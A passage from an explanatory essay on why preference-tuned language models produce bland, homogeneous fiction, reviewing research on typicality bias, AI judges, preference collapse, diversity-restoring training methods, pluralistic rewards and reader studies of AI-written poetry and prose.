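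To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of about 0.07.

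The $\alpha$ estimate of 0.57 is for log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so the two can't be combined to get an exponent of 6.7 at $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose two stories are each 500 tokens long, and the more familiar one has a log-probability 0.2 higher per token, or 100 higher in total. Applying 0.57 to the total would put the familiar story 57 points ahead, so readers would practically never choose the other. Applying it per token gives a lead of 0.11, which means that readers choose the familiar story 53% of the time. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ would then multiply the familiar story's odds against the other by about 3, which is still a real push toward the familiar but much weaker than an exponent of 6.7 would produce.

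The estimate also cannot separate typicality bias from the effect of averaging. Suppose readers fall into ten equal groups, each of which loves a different unusual kind of story and ranks the same familiar compromise second. When readers compare the compromise with any one of the unusual stories, nine in ten choose the compromise. The pooled data would show a strong preference for the familiar even though every reader's favorite is unusual. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to estimate $\alpha$ separately for each reader, but the HelpSteer estimate pools ratings from different people.

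A base model may also assign a higher probability to the clearer and better organized of two equally correct answers, so part of the measured bias may be a preference for competent writing. HelpSteer consists of general requests to a chatbot, so the size of the bias could be quite different for fiction.

A preference for the familiar among raters also doesn't easily explain why training favors "Elias" and "lighthouse", since those words were rare in the web text OLMo first learned from.

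### Do trained judges favor predictable writing?

Typicality bias could also come from AI judges, such as those that labeled many of Xia and colleagues' story pairs. If post-training makes models both write predictably and rate predictable writing higher, each generation of models could push the next further toward the familiar.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with the same OLMo-2 and Zephyr versions that wrote the stories. Each version read 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, and they recorded the probability it gave to each story being better. They then estimated how much that probability depended on the difference in the stories' predictability, holding length fixed.

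Post-training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten prompts, but growth of more than about 5 points is unlikely even for the pairs that differ most. OLMo-2's base model already favored predictable stories by about 2.5 points on an average pair, while Zephyr's slightly favored less predictable ones. Any bias toward predictable stories in OLMo-2's judges therefore predates post-training.

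Training did damage the judges in another way. The researchers tested each judge by pairing a story with a copy that had its words in random order. When asked which was more creative, both base models usually chose the real story, but every trained version failed. Zephyr's supervised version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which story was better. Developers who ask a small trained model to pick the more creative story may therefore get labels that have little to do with creativity, though not labels that favor bland work.

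The two stories in each pair always came from different stages of training, so a judge that preferred later models' stories would appear to prefer predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to make pairs from one version of Zephyr that differed only in predictability. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one, a river appears on a map and then turns out not to have existed for centuries. They rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. This was probably the right choice, given how many of the less predictable stories contained contradictions. The HelpSteer raters may also have had good reason to prefer more predictable answers, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues matched the answers only for correctness.

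This study covers two families of small models, and no human judged the main set of pairs. It shows that a self-reinforcing loop through AI judges is probably weak in these families, but it does not test the bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute to people.

### Optimizing any single score too hard

Training against a score can make stories alike whatever the score rewards. Suppose only 55% of readers prefer one story to another, which corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, which is an optimization strength of 10, the exact solution of the objective multiplies the preferred story's odds against its rival by $e^{0.2 \times 10} = e^2$, or about 7.4. If the starting model writes the two equally often, the trained generator writes the preferred one 88% of the time.

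Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which training practically ignores a minority's preference. In their example, 51% of people prefer one response to another, and a reward model that represents this split perfectly gives the two responses scores that differ by only 0.04. The best generator always writes the majority's choice if there is no drift penalty, and still writes it 88% of the time with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.02$.

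The drift penalty prevents total collapse here but adds a different bias, toward whatever the starting model already wrote. Suppose the starting model writes the compromise nine times as often as the bleak story, but 70% of readers prefer the bleak story. With $\beta = 1$, the trained generator still writes the bleak story only 21% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from a Llama model, it usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, even where the reward model scored them much closer together. They suspect this is partly because the responses differ in length, since a longer response's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so is usually lower.

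Hard optimization can make a generator's stories alike whether or not the favored work is bland, so it doesn't explain blandness by itself. It does matter for the claim about averaging, because a generator may write compromise stories nearly every time even if pooled ratings favor them only slightly.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the drift penalty with a reward for variety, which makes the probability of a response proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. A 55/45 split among readers then gives a 55/45 split in the output. For the three stories with fitted scores of 1.03, 1.17 and 0, a model trained this way would write them 40%, 46% and 14% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds, standard training would lead it to write the second story 80% of the time and the third almost never. The new method keeps the minority's stories in the output, but the second story still comes first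 because its lead comes from pooling the readers' comparisons.

In their experiments, the method reduced the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences by 29% for a Llama model and 41% for a smaller one. They had to restrict the method to text that was plausible under the starting model. Without that restriction, the smaller model's output became extremely improbable, which they attribute to the method allowing meaningless text. The training data were conversations with an assistant, not fiction.

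### Filters for safety and copyright

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers' filtering for safety or copyright may have shaped the recurring story elements. Such filtering could make fiction bland even without any disagreement among readers. It might remove violent or disturbing scenes and steer a model away from recognizable characters toward generic ones that nobody owns, such as a lighthouse keeper.

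Filtering and averaging would remove different stories. A safety filter has no reason to remove the bleak story that ends with an inventory of a kitchen, even though half the readers dislike it. It might remove a brutal thriller that nearly everyone enjoys. OLMo's drop in anger and disgust, but not in sadness, would fit a filter aimed at hostility. This is weak evidence, because supervised training on examples of polite prose could have the same effect. To test whether the filter is responsible, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it.

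### Methods that bring variety back

Researchers have tried many ways of restoring variety, the simplest of which is a prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for five stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. Across several commercial and open models, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly did, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, post-training must have left much of the variety in place and mainly changed what the model writes by default.

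The effect may depend on the model. Nik Khah and Bahreini prompted Zephyr to write a story it would give a probability below 10%, and the results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories. The model seemed to default to apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be what a base model would predict for an unusual story. Zephyr is small, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from their prompt.

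In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by a measure of how different the winning story is from the other stories written for the same prompt, so the model learns more from unusual winners than from ordinary ones. They trained on Reddit stories, using upvotes as the measure of quality. Their best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories about as varied as a human-written collection and similar in quality to those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

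Their weights could in principle protect divisive work. Suppose the bleak story differs from the other drafts three times as much as the compromise does. If readers split evenly and each choice is a separate training pair, the weights shift the split to 75/25 in favor of the bleak story. But an upvote total gives each pair only one winner. If the compromise has more upvotes, the bleak story loses, and the weight only makes that loss count for less. The method also rewards stories unlike the others, whether or not they divide readers.

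Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) got much worse results when they reran this method on their own selection of Reddit stories in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*. Variety rose, but fewer than 2% of the stories were complete, and human evaluators rated their quality 1.8 out of 5. Chung and colleagues had warned that quality falls when there are too few stories per prompt, which might explain the difference.

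In an alternative method, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos first trained a base model further on novels and other long-form fiction. They then used reinforcement learning to reward groups of ten stories that spread evenly over nine genres, three tones and three narrative styles and that shared few names. An AI judge also checked that each story was complete and followed the prompt. The ordinary Llama model's stories were 42% as far apart in meaning as human stories written for the same prompts, and the new model's were 76%. Human evaluators rated the new model's stories 4.0 out of 5 for quality and 3.9 for variety, while the rival methods scored 3.0 or lower for variety.

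Researchers tested whether post-training causes the narrowing. They subtracted the base model's parameters from those of its post-trained version to isolate what post-training changed, then added a chosen fraction of that difference to the model they had trained on fiction. The larger the fraction, the better the model followed instructions and finished its stories, and the less varied its stories became. This is good evidence that post-training reduces variety, but the difference combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the test doesn't show which of them is responsible.

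Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, restored variety by mixing in writing from the base model. They produced 12,000 training texts in which a base model and its post-trained version took turns, marked most of the base model's passages, and fine-tuned the post-trained version on the result. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, measures of variety in meaning and plot structure both rose by about half, while coherence and relevance to the prompt dropped somewhat. Across their models, annotators rated the fine-tuned version's stories more creative than the original post-trained version's in 70.3% of comparisons. These annotators did not penalize the more varied model, though they may not have enjoyed its stories more.

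*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of preference data, lists further methods of this kind. One selects rare but high-quality responses, another rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness, and a third trains on many different valid outputs. As the survey describes them, all three change which outputs training favors, not how it combines readers' judgments.

Chung and colleagues kept the pooled upvotes and still got more varied stories, so pooled labels do not make sameness inevitable. But none of these experiments compares training on pooled ratings with training on separate readers' ratings, so none can show whether pooling causes blandness. The measures of variety above can also miss blandness, because a model could score well on all of them by writing stories in many genres that are each designed to upset nobody.

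### Rewards that keep readers apart

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) changes the pooling itself by replacing the single reward model with a set of them and fine-tuning a separate language model on each. The method calibrates the set so that the share of reward models preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do. If half the readers prefer a bleak story to a farce, half the reward models should too. The method does not require knowing who made each choice or sorting readers into groups beforehand.

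For fiction, that advantage is also a limitation. Suppose readers split evenly between the bleak story and the farce, and again between a bleak ghost story and a comic one. One set of reward models might contain a model that prefers both bleak stories and another that prefers both comic ones. Another set might contain two models that each prefer one bleak story and one comic one. Both sets match the votes perfectly, but if the same people chose the bleak story each time, only the first set reflects readers' tastes. Anonymous votes don't show whether the same people did, so any tendency to recover the real taste groups has to come from how the models generalize. Records of who chose what would remove the ambiguity.

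Nobody appears to have trained separate story generators on the judgments of different taste groups and compared them with one trained on the pooled judgments. Krea's image model comes closest, but its team changed too many other things at the same time for a clean comparison.

### The same comparisons, pooled and separated

A clean experiment would use one set of comparisons twice. Each reader would judge many pairs from a shared pool of bleak stories, farces, compromises and ordinary drafts, and would see some pairs again weeks later. The researchers would record who made each choice, use some of the choices to sort readers into taste groups, and test whether those groups predict the remaining choices.

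Researchers would train one reward model on all readers' comparisons and a separate one on each taste group's comparisons. Each group's model would learn from less data, which could change the results for reasons unrelated to taste. To control for this, the researchers would also divide the same readers at random into groups of the same sizes and train a reward model on each random group's comparisons.

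Every generator would start from the same model and use the same optimizer, but the researchers should adjust $\beta$ for each one until all have moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Readers within a taste group agree with each other more than readers overall do, so the group's reward model would score stories further apart than the pooled one. With the same $\beta$, the group's generator would move much further from the starting model and might lose variety for that reason alone.

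New readers, sorted into taste groups in the same way, would then rate stories from every generator and from the starting model without knowing which model wrote each one. Software can measure how alike the stories are. To measure blandness, the researchers would count how often one group rates a story very high and another rates it very low.

If averaging is the cause, generators trained on taste groups will write more divisive stories than those trained on random groups, whose stories should resemble the pooled generator's. If typicality bias is the main cause, the taste-group generators will write familiar stories that few people dislike, as the pooled generator does. If hard optimization causes the sameness, every generator will repeat itself about equally, though the taste-group generators will repeat different stories. If the flattening comes from supervised fine-tuning or the base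 model, the starting model's stories will already be about as flat as the others. Several of these explanations may be partly true, but comparing how divisive the taste-group and random-group generators' stories are would give an estimate of how much averaging contributes.

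## Do readers want the compromise work?

Whatever makes machine-written fiction flat, the flatness harms readers only if they would prefer something else. A developer who trains a model on pooled judgments can argue that most readers wouldn't.

### The best guess for a stranger

Suppose a stranger types in the house prompt and the model writes one story without knowing whether the stranger likes bleak fiction or farce. The story's expected value to the stranger is the average of its value to each taste group, weighted by the chance that the stranger belongs to that group. If strangers resemble the readers who supplied the judgments, this average is the mean reward. The story with the highest mean is therefore the best single guess any method can make without knowing more about the reader.

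Broad acceptance also protects people from work they would hate. In the earlier example with the groups 0.8 from the middle, everybody values the compromise at 0.73, while readers value their own group's favorite at 1.0 and the other group's at 0.28. The average already includes that low value, so protection is an additional reason to prefer the compromise only for readers who would give up some average enjoyment to avoid a bad surprise.

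All of this supports choosing the work with the highest average rating. When the groups' tastes are far apart, that work is one group's favorite, and training on comparisons can miss it.

A system can also guess which group the reader belongs to and write that group's favorite. With the same numbers, guessing beats the compromise once the guesses are right more than about 62% of the time. Knowing one earlier choice the reader made between a bleak story and a farce might be enough to reach that accuracy.

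The defense also depends on the reader getting only one attempt. If the generator wrote a bleak story or a farce at random, readers could stop after a page and ask again whenever they got the wrong kind. They would abandon one story on average before getting the right one, and would still do better than with the compromise if they lost less than 0.27 by abandoning a story. But this works only if the next story differs from the last, and OLMo's repeated attempts at the same ending became much more alike after preference tuning.

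### Chatbot poems and famous poets

The best-known evidence that ordinary readers like a chatbot's default writing comes from Porter and Machery's (2024) *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. In its second experiment, 696 people each read ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in the styles of five other poets. Participants rated each poem on fourteen qualities, such as how good, beautiful or moving it was, on seven-point scales. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed the public data from this experiment.

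The researchers told one group that named poets had written the poems, told another that an AI program had, and told the remaining 230 people nothing about who wrote them. Smithsonian Magazine reported that this last group rated the chatbot's poems higher on average than the human poets' poems. People who were told the poems were by humans gave higher ratings than people who were told they were by AI, regardless of who had actually written them.

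Readers who had to guess a poem's source also tended to credit a person with the poems they liked. Chen and colleagues found that, for both kinds of poem, each extra point in a poem's quality rating went with an 11.5-point rise in the chance that the reader judged it human. The ratings therefore show what readers like when they don't know the source, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a poem knows that a machine wrote it.

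Davis (2024) replied to the paper in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. The two results are compatible, since a computer scientist who dislikes a poem and a lay reader who enjoys it may want different things from poetry, as Marco and colleagues' two reader profiles suggest.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, a newer experiment on Czech poetry, found a similar preference with a better model. Researchers cut 16 poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza of each, and showed 126 readers either the model's stanza or the poet's. Readers gave the model's stanzas an average of 2.0 for liking and the poets' 1.4. The answers ran from "no" to "yes" in five steps, and the averages imply that the researchers scored them from 0 to 4. If so, the model's average was equal to the middle answer, "I can't decide."

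Half of the material came from contemporary poems, which were mostly in free verse and were the least conventional originals. The model's continuations of these were also more conventional than the originals. Readers rated them as rhyming more (1.08 against 0.31) and making more sense (2.49 against 1.61). One original describes two old acquaintances meeting among tanks of luminous jellyfish, with an allusion to a war memorial outside. GPT-4.5 continued it with a rhymed moment of romance that the researchers compared to clichéd love poetry. They do not report which version readers preferred.

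Both experiments support part of the defense because they suggest that default machine poetry does not disappoint most lay readers. But they compare machine poems with poets' work, so they don't test whether readers prefer a compromise to a divisive work when the writers are equally good. A famous poem may lose to a machine poem because it is difficult or depends on knowledge that readers don't have. The averages also don't distinguish a poem that nearly everyone mildly likes from one that some readers love and others dislike.

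### Passages in one author's voice

If general readers wanted inoffensive prose, they should like a model with a distinctive voice less. In an experiment reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, plus 20 excerpts from the author being imitated. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

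The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They saw only the two passages when judging writing quality, but also saw the author's original when judging style.

The study gives most results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look more lopsided than they are. Trained readers' odds ratio for the quality of prompted passages was 0.13. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table converts the other figures for prompted passages in the same way. The figures for fine-tuned passages come directly from the study.

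| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted models | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained readers, match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Trained readers rejected the prompted passages, while general readers slightly preferred them for quality. The general readers' preference fits the result of a blind quiz by *The New York Times*, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text. But general readers agreed with one another very little. Their kappa on the quality of prompted passages was 0.08, so two of them made the same choice about 55% of the time, compared with about 77% for trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to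 diverse tastes, though indifference would also produce it.

Both groups chose the AI passage more often when the model was fine-tuned on one author. If the Bradley-Terry formula held across the two comparisons, general readers would choose a fine-tuned passage over a prompted one about 63% of the time, and trained readers 79%. Nobody compared the two kinds of passage directly, and the prompted passages covered more authors. Still, the figures suggest that general readers accept a model's default prose but don't prefer it to something more distinctive.

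The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat." Training on one author may avoid this blandness because it makes that author's sentences more probable, whether or not other readers would have voted for them. Even training on all 30 authors at once would not average them the way a pooled score does. A model that imitated the whole collection perfectly would write like one author in one passage and another in the next, while a model trained hard to maximize a pooled score would mostly use whichever voice scored best.

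However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging ratings, because the fine-tuning used no ratings. Imitating an author could remove habits that came from preference tuning, supervised fine-tuning or safety filters. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained readers, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between looking machine-made and losing before fine-tuning and practically none of it afterward, but the clichés could have come from any stage of training.

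The authors were also prizewinners, so the model learned from prose that was better as well as narrower in style. A fairer test would fine-tune the same model on the same amount of text by many good authors. If readers liked those passages just as much, the single voice would not explain their preference.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Ratings of individual works can rise while the works become more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six random stories before being told anything about the use of AI, so each story had about twelve readers.

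Stories by writers with access to one idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness (suitability for the audience and promise as a book) than stories by people working alone. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Readers also found the stories more enjoyable and more likely to contain a twist, though not funnier. Most of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test, while those who had scored high gained little.

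The stories also grew more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to score how close each story's meaning was to the average of the other stories in its group, from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Those changes are small, but scores among people working alone spanned only 8.1 points. Five ideas raised ratings more than one idea did, but did not raise similarity more.

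Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the AI's ideas but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. The two taste groups show how ratings could create a similar problem. If the groups' tastes are fairly close, every writer who wants good ratings from random readers writes the compromise. Everyone would be better off if half the writers wrote bleak stories, half wrote farces and readers chose for themselves, but ratings of single stories don't measure that benefit.

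The dilemma depends on who does the rating, though. When readers choose what to read, a writer can do well by serving a group that others neglect, as the competing channels did in Noam's model of television. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's study grew alike because the writers took their starting points from one AI model, rather than because of readers' tastes. Their stories ended up about 5% closer in meaning to the AI's ideas.

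### Readers far from the middle

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled score serves people with the least common tastes worst. The mismatch grows when a reader's tastes are uncommon in several ways at once. On the bell curve from the earlier example, a reader whose taste is one width away from the central story in a single respect likes it 61% as much as a perfectly matched story. A reader who is that far away in sentiment, pace and violence likes it only 22% as much.

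Defenders of the average can reply that these readers count as much as anyone else in the mean, and that if the story moved toward their tastes, other readers would lose more than they gained. That is true of a single story, but it doesn't explain why everyone should get the same one. Defenders can also argue that current models satisfy most people well enough. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have nothing to compare their model with, and that a minority can be badly served even when overall satisfaction is high.

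An online picture test offers some evidence that the most popular work may be the favorite of only a few people. Chen and colleagues analyzed the test, in which 9,152 people judged 50 pictures, about half of them AI-generated, and named a favorite. The most popular was an AI-generated café scene, but only 642 people chose it, about 7%. Forty-nine of the 50 pictures received at least 30 votes each. The café scene might still be a good compromise if it was nearly everyone else's second choice, but a question about favorites can't show that.

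Gârbacea proposes adapting models to each user and considers style and tone among the most suitable things to adapt, because they mainly affect the person who asked. A shared standard matters for facts and safety, but two readers don't need the same ending to a story. Personalization still requires some information about the reader, so the average is a reasonable guess for a reader's first story but a poor one by the tenth.

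### Range that no single rating records

A culture could lose kinds of writing even if every reader rated every story highly, because ratings don't record the disappointment of people who would have loved a strange book but never see it. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study led by Abdulhai that suggests a similar loss in opinion writing. The number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models. Neutral essays are different from bland fiction, but the result shows that a model's middle position can spread to what people write themselves.

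The reply is that machine-written fiction adds to what already exists, so people can still read human authors, and competing developers might spread out as television channels did. So far they have not done so by default. Models from four developers kept returning to the same lighthouse. Gârbacea concedes that personalization has a drawback too, because a system that always satisfies a reader's present taste may keep that taste from changing. A reader who gets only bleak stories might never discover a liking for farce. The compromise work would not help either, since its readers get neither bleak stories nor farce.

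### Requests for something harsh

A user who asks for a cruel ending has revealed something about what they want. The argument for using average ratings then favors the story rated highest on average by people who make that request, and most of them presumably want a cruel ending. Image reward models failed in this kind of case, scoring a pretty picture higher when the prompt called for an ugly one.

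Pooled ratings can mislead because the people who judge an answer may not be the kind of people who would have asked for it. Suppose a tenth of readers enjoy cruel endings and write nearly all the requests for them. They rate a cruel ending 9 and a softened one 4, while everyone else rates the cruel one 3 and the softened one 6. Averaged over all readers, the softened ending wins 5.8 to 3.6, even though the readers who make most of the requests strongly prefer the cruel one. A developer could avoid this by letting people judge answers to their own prompts, or by having judges rate how well an answer fits the prompt separately from how much they like it.

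A defender might say that users don't always want what they ask for, and that someone who requests a sad story may hope for a gentle one. That justifies caution with a vague prompt, but not with one that spells out the ending. Developers can also refuse content that would harm other people. Gârbacea distinguishes between effects on others and effects on the person asking, a distinction that would allow an unhappy ending in a story someone requested.
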